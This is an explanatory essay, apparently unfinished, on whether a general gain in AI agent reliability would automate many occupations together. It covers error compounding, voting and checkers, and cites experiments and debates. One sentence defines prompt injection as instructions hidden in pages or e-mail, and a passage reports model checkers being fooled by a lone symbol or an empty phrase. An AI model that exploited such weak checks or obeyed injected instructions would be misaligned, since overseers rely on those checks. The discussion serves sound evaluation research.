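# Would one gain in AI reliability automate many occupations at once?

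## What is the claim that reliability is the one missing ability?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task by repeatedly deciding what to do next and doing it, such as opening a file, calling other software or editing a document. Agents can already do many desk-job tasks, but people still check much of what they produce. Some researchers think this is because agents lack only reliability, so one general gain in it could open many occupations to automation at about the same time. Others think agents fail for reasons particular to each kind of work, so each field will need its own fixes.

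Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested language models on bookkeeping in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. They gave the models the real ledger of a non-profit, Hack Club, and asked them to split it into separate files by expense category, then merge the files back into one ledger in date order. A model that made no mistakes would end with the original ledger, so the researchers could measure the damage without writing an answer key. They chained ten such round trips, 20 requests in all, with a variety of edits, and did the same with documents from 51 other fields, including crystallography and sheet music.

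After one round trip the three best models scored between 94% and 97% for faithfulness to the original, averaged over all fields. After ten they scored between 71% and 81%. The averages suggest slow wear, but individual runs looked different: a model would complete some round trips almost perfectly and then lose ten points or more in a single one. Such failures accounted for about 80% of the total loss. Even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had at least one in 38% of its runs. An accountant could find a model like that very useful and would still be unwise to leave it alone with the books. (These were models of early 2026, and stronger ones have since replaced them. They worked without tools in the main experiment; when the researchers gave four of them a basic set of tools, the results got slightly worse.)

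The models in this experiment were capable but not reliable. Capability means that a system can do a task at all, at least sometimes. Reliability is how dependably it does that task. A blog post announcing a study of reliability, *New Paper*, explains the term by describing what people mean by a reliable coworker, which is someone who gets the same thing right today and tomorrow, copes when conditions are slightly unusual, admits to being unsure, and makes mistakes that others can fix. An average success rate measures little of this.

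Arguments about long tasks also need a unit, the step, which is one action or decision in a longer task, such as a tool call, a calculation or an edit. How finely to divide a task into steps is partly a choice. In the ledger test, a step could be one request or each entry that the model moves. The step must therefore be defined before a per-step success rate, the chance *p* that an agent gets one step right, means anything. Engineers count high success rates in nines, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Each further nine cuts failures to a tenth. This count doesn't measure how bad the failures are. An agent that misspells a name in one step out of a hundred has the same success rate as one that deletes a customer database in one step out of a hundred, but the second does much more harm.

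An agent that automates a task needs to be more reliable than one that assists a person, because nobody reviews its output before it takes effect. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example of an agent with a 90% success rate whose failures nobody can predict. People might find it useful as an assistant, but it would be "an unacceptable autonomous system". Princeton's *Key Findings* on the same subject place coding assistants among the uses that can tolerate lower reliability, and customer service and database management among those that need higher reliability.

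By the end of 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day, and AI systems have proved famous theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Their results on ordinary work are less consistent. In July, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reported that agents completed only about one in four tasks on a new benchmark of real work from the University of California, Berkeley. In September, *The rise of AI agents* (Sandle, 2026) described measurable productivity gains in research, scheduling and document handling, but also practical limits that remained on how far agents act alone.

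### The common-threshold view

The strongest form of the common-threshold view holds that AI agents can already do nearly every step in most desk jobs, but can't hold those jobs because they make too many errors. A job involves hundreds of steps, so even a small error rate at each step makes agents unlikely to finish without a mistake. On this view, the errors come from general weaknesses of the underlying model, so a better model makes fewer of them in accounting, logistics and law alike. Because small gains in reliability at each step compound over a long task, a modest improvement takes agents from failing most long tasks to finishing most of them. Employers in many fields then find, at about the same time, that they can stop checking the agents' work.

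Sholto Douglas, then a researcher on Google's Gemini models, gave the core of this argument in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken — How LLMs actually think*. Patel had suggested that agents had not taken off because they could not stay with a task for hours. Douglas thought the reason was "more about nines of reliability". He argued that a model can't work as an agent unless it can chain tasks with a high enough probability of success, so agents "might follow more of a step function". He thought the models of the day were not good enough, but that perhaps "the next increment on model scale means that you get that extra nine". An extra nine that raises reliability from 90% to 99% per step would raise the success rate of a ten-step task from about a third to about nine in ten.

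Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic who took part in the same conversation, explained why a smooth improvement can look like a jump. If a task counts as solved only when every part is right, the chances of getting each part right multiply, so the score stays near zero until each part is very likely to be right. The ability then seems to appear suddenly, although it was "kind of there to begin with".

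Both were explaining why agents did not yet work. Douglas also wanted researchers to measure success on tasks lasting minutes, hours and days, to learn how far each "job family" could be automated. Neither claimed that many occupations would be automated at once. The inference that if agents suddenly work, many occupations will suddenly become automatable goes beyond what they said and needs further assumptions.

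Douglas, one of the argument's clearest advocates, also largely dropped it within about a year. When he and Bricken returned to talk to Patel in May 2025, in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Douglas said the nines were "in retrospect, probably not what's limiting" agents. He now thought agents struggled because they lacked context, because some tasks were too large or too vague, and above all because many kinds of work give no clear signal of whether the result was right. If he is right, fields differ according to how easily anyone can check the work. Bricken disagreed: "I still think that it's the nines of reliability."

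A reliability threshold shared by many occupations could still be far off. In early 2024, a commenter on the LessWrong post *Why I take short timelines seriously* cited such a threshold as a reason to expect general AI late. The commenter suggested that language models might have the same problem as self-driving cars, where it proved "really hard to get from 99% reliable to the necessary 99.9999%". The view is that many fields would cross the threshold together, and it is compatible with a crossing next year or in thirty years.

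### The task-by-task view

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued for the rival position in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 debate with Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He argued that an agent that books travel has to encounter the unusual cases that come up in real travel before it can learn to handle them. Engineers need not write a rule for each case, but the learning will often have to take place "within real organizations doing real tasks". That limits how fast agents can improve, because the data take time to gather and few customers want to be test subjects.

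Narayanan added that whether agents work in a field depends on how much harm a mistake does. Tools that research a question and write a report became useful sooner than agents that shop on the web, because a flawed report wastes some of the reader's time, while a flawed purchase costs money. Narayanan also named two findings that would count against the speed limit: an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell, and any real-world skill that a company had developed mostly in the laboratory, such as drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client. Narayanan conceded that a gap between capability and reliability could close quickly, although a long wait was most likely.

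The economics of training support the same conclusion. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates every US occupation by how well its tasks suit this method: whether a computer can verify the result, engineers can simulate the setting, and the range of possible decisions is manageable. Building each training environment is a fixed cost, so it is worthwhile only for tasks that enough people perform often enough. Developers would therefore leave many small, unusual tasks for last. In 2025, Patel asked Douglas and Bricken whether the field faces "a decade of grinding through these sub-skills" if every skill needs its own environment. Douglas answered that developers can substitute computing power for human effort, and that a model with a good enough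 final reward will eventually work out for itself how to earn it.

### A different single gate

Some people expect a sudden, general change but don't think reliability itself is the missing ability. Cotra suspected that one or two deeper abilities were still below human level, namely noticing and correcting one's own errors, and learning from little data. Once agents have these abilities, developers won't need to improve reliability field by field, because an agent that catches its own errors is reliable wherever it works. AI's performance might then become more even across tasks, and that "might happen all at once". In the 2025 conversation, Patel asked about a related ability that models lack, learning on the job. People learn from a manager's explanation of what went wrong or from noticing where they got stuck, and language model training includes little like this.

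Ege Erdil doubts that any such ability will arrive soon. According to the *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he argues that agency and common sense lag far behind mathematics and coding, with no clear upward trend and no good benchmark to show one. Matthew Barnett agreed in the same conversation that the failures were real but expected them to be solved faster than Erdil did.

Cotra's version and the common-threshold view predict much the same future, but the signs to watch for differ. In Cotra's version, the sign is agents that recover from mistakes in unfamiliar work, though their rate of first-try errors might hardly change.

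### Four premises

The common-threshold view combines several claims, and someone can accept one while rejecting the next. It helps to separate them:

1. Errors accumulate: long tasks fail because small errors add up over many steps.
2. Errors have shared causes: one improvement lowers them in every field.
3. Requirements are similar: occupations need about the same level of reliability before anyone hands the work over.
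4. Little else stands in the way: once agents are reliable enough, employers use them.

There is good reason to take the accumulation of errors seriously. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and all the knowledge that a simple task required, and the models still went wrong as the task got longer. But "accumulate" can mean either that many slight errors add up to a bad result or that each step carries a small risk of one ruinous error. The ledger experiment mostly showed ruinous errors, which may need a different remedy. Douglas's later diagnosis is a more basic challenge to this account, because an agent that lacks crucial context will fail a short task as surely as a long one.

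The ledger experiment partly supports both sides on whether reliability gains in different fields have a shared cause. Over sixteen months, the average score of OpenAI's models after 20 requests rose from 14.7% to 71.5% across all 52 fields, which looks like general improvement. But when Laban and colleagues counted a model as ready for a field only if it scored at least 98% after 20 requests, 17 of the 19 models were ready in Python programming, while the best model was ready in only 11 fields. Cotra sketched a middle possibility in which ten million practice runs on video games cut the number of real-world examples needed to train an AI lawyer from ten million to 10,000. Law would still need some data of its own.

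The claim about similar requirements looks the weakest. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* points out that the length of task an AI can manage varies by orders of magnitude between kinds of task and depends heavily on the required success rate. In the LessWrong discussion, another commenter replied to the comparison with self-driving cars that robots could start in places without people, such as mines and closed-off parts of warehouses, where one failure in a hundred is tolerable. They could then spread as the error rate fell. Even if the causes were perfectly shared, such differences would spread the change over a longer period. As an illustration, if error rates everywhere halved each year, a field that tolerates one failure in 20 tasks would be ready between six and seven years before a field that tolerates one in 2,000.

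*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* lists costs, wages and legal constraints as other reasons why people may keep doing a task that AI could learn. Narayanan listed expense and prompt injection among the barriers to a working personal assistant. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions to an AI agent in a web page or e-mail that it reads.

The full view needs all four premises. Without accumulation, a small gain would not set off a steep rise. Without shared causes, each field would have its own steep rise at its own time. If requirements differ widely, a general improvement opens occupations to automation one after another. If other obstacles are large, employers still wait after agents become reliable enough.

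Weaker versions of the claim need fewer assumptions. Accumulation alone supports the claim that agents in a given field can go quickly from failing long tasks to finishing them, which someone who holds the task-by-task view can accept. If the causes are also shared, reliability rises in all fields together. If occupations also have similar requirements, many become technically ready within a short period, even if laws and habits delay the hand-over by years.

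## Why can a small gain per step make much longer tasks possible?

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the result of one step doesn't affect the next, and a single mistake ruins the task. The agent then completes two steps with probability *p* × *p*, and *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time.

The same formula gives the longest task that the agent completes with some chosen probability *s*. Setting *p*ⁿ equal to *s* and taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), and so:

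*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

The table shows roughly how many steps this allows.

| Success per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 90% of the time | Steps completed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

Each extra nine of reliability per step, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, makes the tasks an agent can complete at a given success rate about ten times as long. For automation, the length it can complete 99% of the time matters most. An employer who wants 100-step tasks done correctly 99% of the time needs an agent that gets about 99.99% of steps right. An agent that gets 99% of steps right can finish a 69-step task about half the time, but it meets the employer's standard only on one-step tasks.

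When errors are rare, ln(*p*) is almost exactly −(1 − *p*), so the task length completed half the time is about 0.69 divided by the per-step error rate. Small gains look powerful because this divisor is small. Going from 99.0% to 99.1% per step adds about 8 steps to that length, while going from 99.8% to 99.9% adds about 350. The second gain is also only a tenth of a percentage point, but it removes half of the remaining errors, which may not be a small achievement. Nikhil Mungel, an engineer writing for VentureBeat, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that "every single nine is the same amount of work". If that is right, each equal amount of work cuts the error rate tenfold and so multiplies the length by ten.

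Sinha and colleagues use the formula to explain why progress can seem to slow down when it hasn't. For a model with a 50% chance of finishing a 32-step task to have the same chance on a 64-step task, its accuracy per step must rise from 97.9% to 98.9%. Doubling the length again requires only another half a percentage point. A benchmark of short questions would therefore show shrinking gains while the length of tasks the model could finish kept doubling.

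### Is there a threshold?

Sinha and colleagues also write that small gains pay off above a "certain (high) threshold" of accuracy per step, and point to sharp growth beyond 80%, but the formula contains no such threshold. Halving the error rate doubles the task length, whether the rate starts at 2% or at 0.02%. On an ordinary chart the curve seems to turn upwards, but where it does so depends on the chart's height. With logarithmic scales for length and error rate, the curve is almost a straight line.

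A threshold does appear when task length is fixed. For a task of *n* steps, the success rate reaches 10% when the per-step error rate is about 2.3/*n*, and 90% when it is about 0.105/*n*. For 100 steps, the agent has to go from getting 97.7% of steps right to getting 99.9% right. That gain of about two percentage points requires 22 times fewer errors, or between four and five halvings of the error rate.

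How sudden this would feel depends on how fast error rates fall. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete with 50% success, measured by how long they take humans, has doubled about every seven months since 2019. If error rates halved at that pace, an agent would go from 10% to 90% success on a given task in about two and a half years, and from 90% to 99% in another two. That is fast by the standards of most occupations, but it would still take years.

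Under the same assumptions, a task twice as long becomes possible once the error rate per step halves again. Tasks of 50 and 100 steps would become possible about seven months apart, and tasks of 10 and 1,000 steps nearly four years apart. The formula therefore gives the common-threshold view some support, but only for tasks of similar length in fields with similar error rates.

Dividing a task into smaller steps doesn't change the formula's result, since ten steps at 99.9% are equivalent to one larger step at 99%. But the result can change greatly if one leaves out steps that don't matter. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run of 98 actions in which only two changed anything outside the agent, by renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. At 99% per step, an agent gets all 98 steps right 37% of the time and both of two steps right 98% of the time. Errors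 can also add steps, because an agent that keeps failing and retrying can turn twenty operations into eighty.

### A long task with nothing hard in it

Sinha and colleagues saw models go wrong on a simple task, keeping a running sum. They supplied the knowledge as a dictionary that assigned whole numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words, and the plan as a list of words given one per turn. At each turn, the model looked up the word's number and added it to the total. The researchers tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and had them answer without writing out any reasoning.

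All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, the largest Qwen3, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant success rate of about 95.5% per turn would produce that result, but the model did much better than that on the first turn. The models made almost no errors when they only looked up numbers or only added two of them. They had trouble doing both while keeping track of the total.

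Larger models lasted for many more turns, although the smaller ones could already do each turn. This is good evidence that, at least on this one task, general improvement can let models work for longer without adding knowledge of how to do the work.

The models also became less accurate as a run went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of a model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free record, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, and greater model size did not prevent this. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a model trained to predict likely text will follow a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

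Self-conditioning explains why performance gets worse after the first error, so it matters most in work where someone could still correct that error. It can't explain why the runs failed, because the researchers counted a run as failed at its first error.

Thinking, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, removed the effect. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to think were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers in the record were all wrong or all right. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may make models produce the right result instead of a likely continuation, or that the models may start afresh because their earlier reasoning is no longer in the record.

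Thinking also greatly extended what models could do in one turn. The researchers measured the longest list of words each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, a very large model, could not manage more than six words without reasoning, while R1, its thinking counterpart, managed over 100. Among the leading models of 2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the simple formula applied, GPT-5 got about 99.99% of steps right and Gemini about 99.81%. A difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point would then account for a list 18 times as long. The leap from DeepSeek-V3 to R1 came from a new way of training and running models, and was not a small gain per step.

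### Later results

Adding up numbers is an unusually well-defined task, and Sinha and colleagues describe success at it as necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, September 2026) reports a harder test of the same kind. The small open model gpt-oss-120b had to compute MD5, a digital fingerprint of a text, through 196 calls to simple tools. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to carry four large numbers from call to call without error. If it got each step right 99% of the time, it would succeed in about 14% of runs. Of the 34 runs that produced an answer on the better of two hosting services, 21 were correct, which corresponds to about 99.75% accuracy per step. Another 71 runs on that service produced no answer, though the researchers had stopped some of these during development.

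The model's performance depended heavily on how much of its own work it could see. When Pai and Xian removed its earlier reasoning from the record, the same model usually failed within the first 12 to 24 steps. This counts against the idea that models do better without their old reasoning, though the best arrangement probably depends on the model and the task. It also means that engineers can change *p* by changing the software around a model, without changing the model itself.

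The strongest recent models still do worse on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), a test of building working 3D scenes in code, GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-step tasks was about a fifth of its score on short ones. The same was true of Claude Fable 5.1 running inside Anthropic's coding tool, but GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it ran inside OpenAI's. On *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of real-world computer work, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20–24% of tasks that take under 45 minutes, while no model finished more than 10% of those that take well over two hours. Longer tasks may also be harder at each step, so these declines alone don't show that errors compound.

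If the error rate rises during a task, the same improvement in reliability adds less to the length of task an AI can complete. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models an error rate that grows steadily with the number of steps. Where that growth is the main source of errors, halving the error rate allows tasks only about 1.4 times as long, instead of twice as long. But the growth made only a modest difference in the study, which covered tasks of up to 60 steps.

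A falling success curve doesn't show that the error rate per step is rising, because success also falls with task length when the rate is constant. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, makes this point and scores the parts of each step separately, which shows patterns that a single value of *p* for the whole step would hide. In a 400-step ledger task, a small non-thinking Qwen3 model had to number each entry, do a sum and recognise entries it had seen before. It made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps, but its error rate at recognising repeated entries rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second, partly because the later repeats were of entries further back.

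### Does one mistake ruin the task?

In 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the compounding formula to argue that language models were doomed. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. LeCun explains in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* that each token has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable ones. If that chance is *e*, an answer of *n* tokens stays reasonable with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer. The algebra is right both here and in Douglas's argument that agents needed more nines, but LeCun lengthened the task at a fixed error rate, while Douglas lowered the error rate for a fixed task.

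LeCun himself called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". Fridman suggested that training on mostly true text might pull a model back towards the truth. LeCun replied that developers can train a model to answer perhaps 80% of what people ask, but that it can produce nonsense on requests unlike any in its training. If he is right, the error rate varies with how familiar the request is, which fits the task-by-task view better than a single threshold.

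The formula is also hard to reconcile with the coherent, many-page documents that models routinely write. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that at an error rate of 1% per token, half of all answers would have gone wrong after about 70 tokens, which is less than a long paragraph. Either the models' error rate is tiny, or most errors don't matter, or the models repair them.

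Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only 5–10% of tokens carry a real risk of error, because the rest follow from grammar and from what the model has already written. If a 1,000-token answer contains 90 risky tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, it will be correct about 40% of the time. If all 1,000 tokens carried that risk, it would almost never be correct. Arbuzov and colleagues based this account on other people's findings and have not yet fitted it to data, so it is more an explanation of how the formula could fail than evidence that it does.

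They also point out that models often correct themselves partway through an answer. In Miranda's simple model of this, an agent is either on track or off track, and when off track it has some chance of getting back at each step. If it goes off track at 1% of steps and has a 20% chance of returning, it will be on track about 95% of the time, however long the task is. Some mistakes can't be repaired, such as deleting the only copy of a file. If an agent makes mistakes at 1% of steps, repairs nine in ten of them, and the tenth is fatal, its fatal error rate is 0.1% per step. The task length it can complete half the time then rises from 69 steps to 693, the same gain as raising its reliability per step from 99% to 99.9% without any repair. This is why Cotra could expect a sudden change even if agents' first-try errors hardly decline.

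So far, agents are poor at repairing their mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and scientific data analysis, with human annotators marking the first mistake in each. After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs. They never noticed the mistake in 38.5% of runs, and when nothing visibly broke, they caught it in only about one run in seven.

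Errors also came in clusters. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026) treats *p*ⁿ as an upper limit on success because errors cascade in this way. But clustering can also leave more runs without errors. If 100 errors fall at random across 100 runs, about 37 runs have none, compared with at least 90 if the errors come in clusters of ten, each within a single run. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, finds that in practice runs tend to go either well or disastrously wrong. It calls independent compounding "a useful null model", meaning a baseline to compare results with.

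A sensible step after a mistake does not undo the damage, and a simple two-state model such as Miranda's leaves this out. Rahman and colleagues found that computer-use agents follow a wrong step with a correct one 42% of the time. Given their figures, Miranda's model predicts that these agents would be on track 89% of the time, but they solved only 19% of the tasks in which they had made a mistake. In 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct.

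Software agents did far better, solving 72% of tasks after a mistake, although the mistake went unrecognized in their own reasoning 76% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the agents' surroundings, where a failing test or an error message reveals what the agent missed and a passing test confirms the repair. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had no such help in fixing it. *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a survival game, reports a similar pattern. Most agents eventually recovered from errors that triggered a message, often after much trial and error. Without an error message, they left out steps that they had read about at the start.

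## Can repetition and checking make an unreliable agent reliable?

If an agent is poor at repairing its own mistakes, engineers can have it do each step several times and use the majority answer. Suppose a step has two possible answers, such as whether an invoice is a duplicate, and each attempt independently has a 10% chance of being wrong. The majority of three attempts is wrong if at least two are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. With five attempts, the probability falls to 0.86%.

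| One attempt is wrong | Majority of 3 is wrong | Majority of 5 is wrong | Majority of 11 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.86% | 0.03% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |

Voting at each step makes an agent much more reliable over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 100 steps without an error about once in 38,000 tries. With a majority vote of five attempts at every step, it succeeds 42% of the time, and with eleven attempts, 97%. The improvement comes entirely from running more attempts, with no change to the model.

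Unlike the formula *p*ⁿ, voting has a true threshold. If a single attempt is wrong less than half the time, enough votes can make the error rate as small as one likes, but if it is wrong more often than that, adding votes raises the error rate.

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures given in 1952 and printed in 1956, John von Neumann studied machines in which every part misfires at random. In the simplest scheme, three copies of a circuit do the same calculation and another part, which can also misfire, passes on the majority's answer. If parts misfire less than one time in six, repeating this arrangement holds the error at a stable level not far above that of a single part. If they misfire more often, the error drifts towards 50%, which makes the output no better than a random guess.

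A limit of one failure in six is the best case. Von Neumann's proof for circuits in general required parts that fail less than 0.73% of the time, and each further step in a calculation roughly tripled the number of parts. A calculation 160 steps deep would have needed more parts than there were then thought to be electrons in the universe. A better design replaced each wire with a bundle of wires and worked if parts failed less than about 1.07% of the time. With parts that fail 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in about 3% of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 in about three out of ten billion.

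AI agents have an easier limit to meet because ordinary software counts their votes and almost never miscounts. When a step has many possible answers, the limit can be even easier to meet, since the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, said in its announcement, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), that reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 had failed completely beyond about eight disks when they worked alone.

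The researchers used a new call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that isn't trained for long reasoning, for each move. The prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position and a procedure for finding the next move. The procedure alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. The model returned a move and the new position, and the software passed both to the next call.

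For each move, the software kept collecting answers until one had three more votes than any other. If each attempt is right with probability *p* and all the wrong answers agree, the wrong answer wins with probability 1/(1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))³). If 10% of attempts are wrong, the wrong answer wins 0.14% of the time. The vote takes fewer than four attempts on average, because the software makes extra attempts only when answers disagree.

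GPT-4.1 mini erred far less often than that, roughly once in a thousand moves. At that rate, one pass through the million-move puzzle without voting would contain about a thousand errors. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes would still leave about one error, while a lead of three would reduce the chance of any error to about 0.1%. Each further vote cuts the error rate about a thousandfold, so a lead of four would keep the risk at about 0.1% over a billion moves. In the actual run, the system solved the puzzle without an error.

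Taking three votes per move required more than three million model calls, and these first three rounds of voting accounted for nearly all the cost. Small models made errors at rates comparable to more advanced reasoning models on this task, and Meyerson and colleagues estimated that choosing GPT-4.1 mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models.

The attempts were not fully independent, as some moves drew several wrong answers more often than chance would predict. The researchers reduced this problem by discarding any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because a long answer about a simple move usually contains muddled reasoning. One move still took 18 votes. In both of the wrong answers published for that move, the model mistook the bottom disk on the same peg for the top one. It wrote out the resulting position differently each time, so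 the software counted the two as separate answers, which split the wrong vote.

Few jobs resemble this puzzle. Each move has one right answer, so software can compare answers character by character, and everything the model needs fits into a short prompt. The moves don't get harder as the puzzle gets longer, and a person supplied the plan. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program could solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test how well models carry out instructions. Cognizant likewise calls the achievement flawless execution of a known plan. *InfiAgent* (2026), which proposes a rival design for long tasks, describes the method as having limited use in open-ended research.

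Meyerson and colleagues have begun to test work that doesn't come with a plan. In a small experiment, their agents also voted on how to divide a multiplication problem into parts. They multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers with 95% success. But arithmetic is still work whose answers software can compare, and even for such work, voting isn't always the best way to spend money. Sinha and colleagues found that combining parallel outputs on their running-sum task did not match the gains from larger models.

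### When every attempt makes the same mistake

Voting removes only the errors that the attempts don't share. If every attempt makes the same mistake on 1% of steps, more votes can't bring the error rate below 1%.

Researchers often measure how much attempts err together by the average correlation between their errors, ρ, which is 0 if the attempts err independently and 1 if they always err together. *n* attempts then contain as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, and an unlimited number to only about 3.3. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, uses this example to explain why a model tends to repeat its systematic mistakes when it retries a problem. Telling different attempts to use different strategies, such as working backwards, didn't fix this.

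Using models from different companies helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. The three were right about 92% of the time on average, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their correlation of 0.56 made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and a majority vote raised accuracy only to 93.3%. On a second set of comparisons, about the safety of answers, the judges averaged 71% accuracy and their majority vote reached 68%.

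The researchers found much weaker correlation between these leading models and small open ones. A panel that mixed both kinds contained more independent information, but on the first set its majority vote was less accurate than the three leading models' vote because the small models made many more errors. An earlier study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), also found that more accurate models share more of their errors. Better models may therefore need voting less and gain less from it.

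*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an even larger loss of independence. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, that would have happened on less than one. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But Kohli found about the same loss of independence on a different task, choosing the better of two answers.

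Some panels are still worth their cost. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, used 21 judges, equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel was more accurate than any single judge. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a gain of 17.9 percentage points from majority voting on a test of school mathematics, where attempts tended to go wrong in different places. How much voting helps depends on the errors in each kind of work, so an employer would have to measure them.

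### What a checker adds

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Yet at least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. Some of those answers must have been lucky guesses, but a checker that could recognise the right answer would have found it even when most of the models were wrong.

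With a perfect checker, the 50% threshold no longer applies, because the agent can keep trying until the checker accepts an answer. An agent that is right on only one attempt in ten, independently each time, has a 99% chance of producing a right answer within 44 attempts. A perfect checker can therefore make an agent reliable even if it is usually wrong, provided that it can retry enough times and that failed attempts do no harm.

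Real checkers let some errors through. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) calculates how often accepted answers are right when each must pass several similar checks. In one example, the agent is right half the time, and each check passes every right answer and 30% of the wrong ones. After one check, 77% of the accepted answers are right. If the checks erred independently, ten of them would raise this to 99.9994%. With a correlation of 0.3 between checks, ten raise it only to 98.2%, because the errors that survive the first few checks are mostly ones this kind of checker is bad at catching.

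These numbers are invented to show the size of the effect. In the same model, if the checker never catches 5% of the wrong answers, no number of checks raises the accuracy of accepted answers above about 95%. Repeated checking can do harm if the checker also rejects unusual but correct answers, since it may remove those faster than it removes errors. Han suggests using a different kind of checker, such as a software tool or an outside source of evidence.

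Asking a model to check its own work is convenient, but models often miss their own errors. Han cites a finding that 14 open models missed 64.5% of their own errors, although they caught the same errors when someone else appeared to have made them. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images without telling each checker which model had written an answer. All six still accepted their own errors more readily than those of other models.

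Model-based checkers also tend to be lenient. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes one that produced 33.6% false positives (wrong answers accepted) and 16.2% false negatives (right answers rejected) on a set of mathematics problems. Some older models accepted a single symbol or an empty opening phrase in place of an answer. Such responses fooled Llama-3-70B 81% of the time on average but OpenAI's o1 only 6% of the time, so newer checkers may well be harder to fool. Specialised checkers can be too strict instead. One accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones.

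### Who can tell right from wrong?

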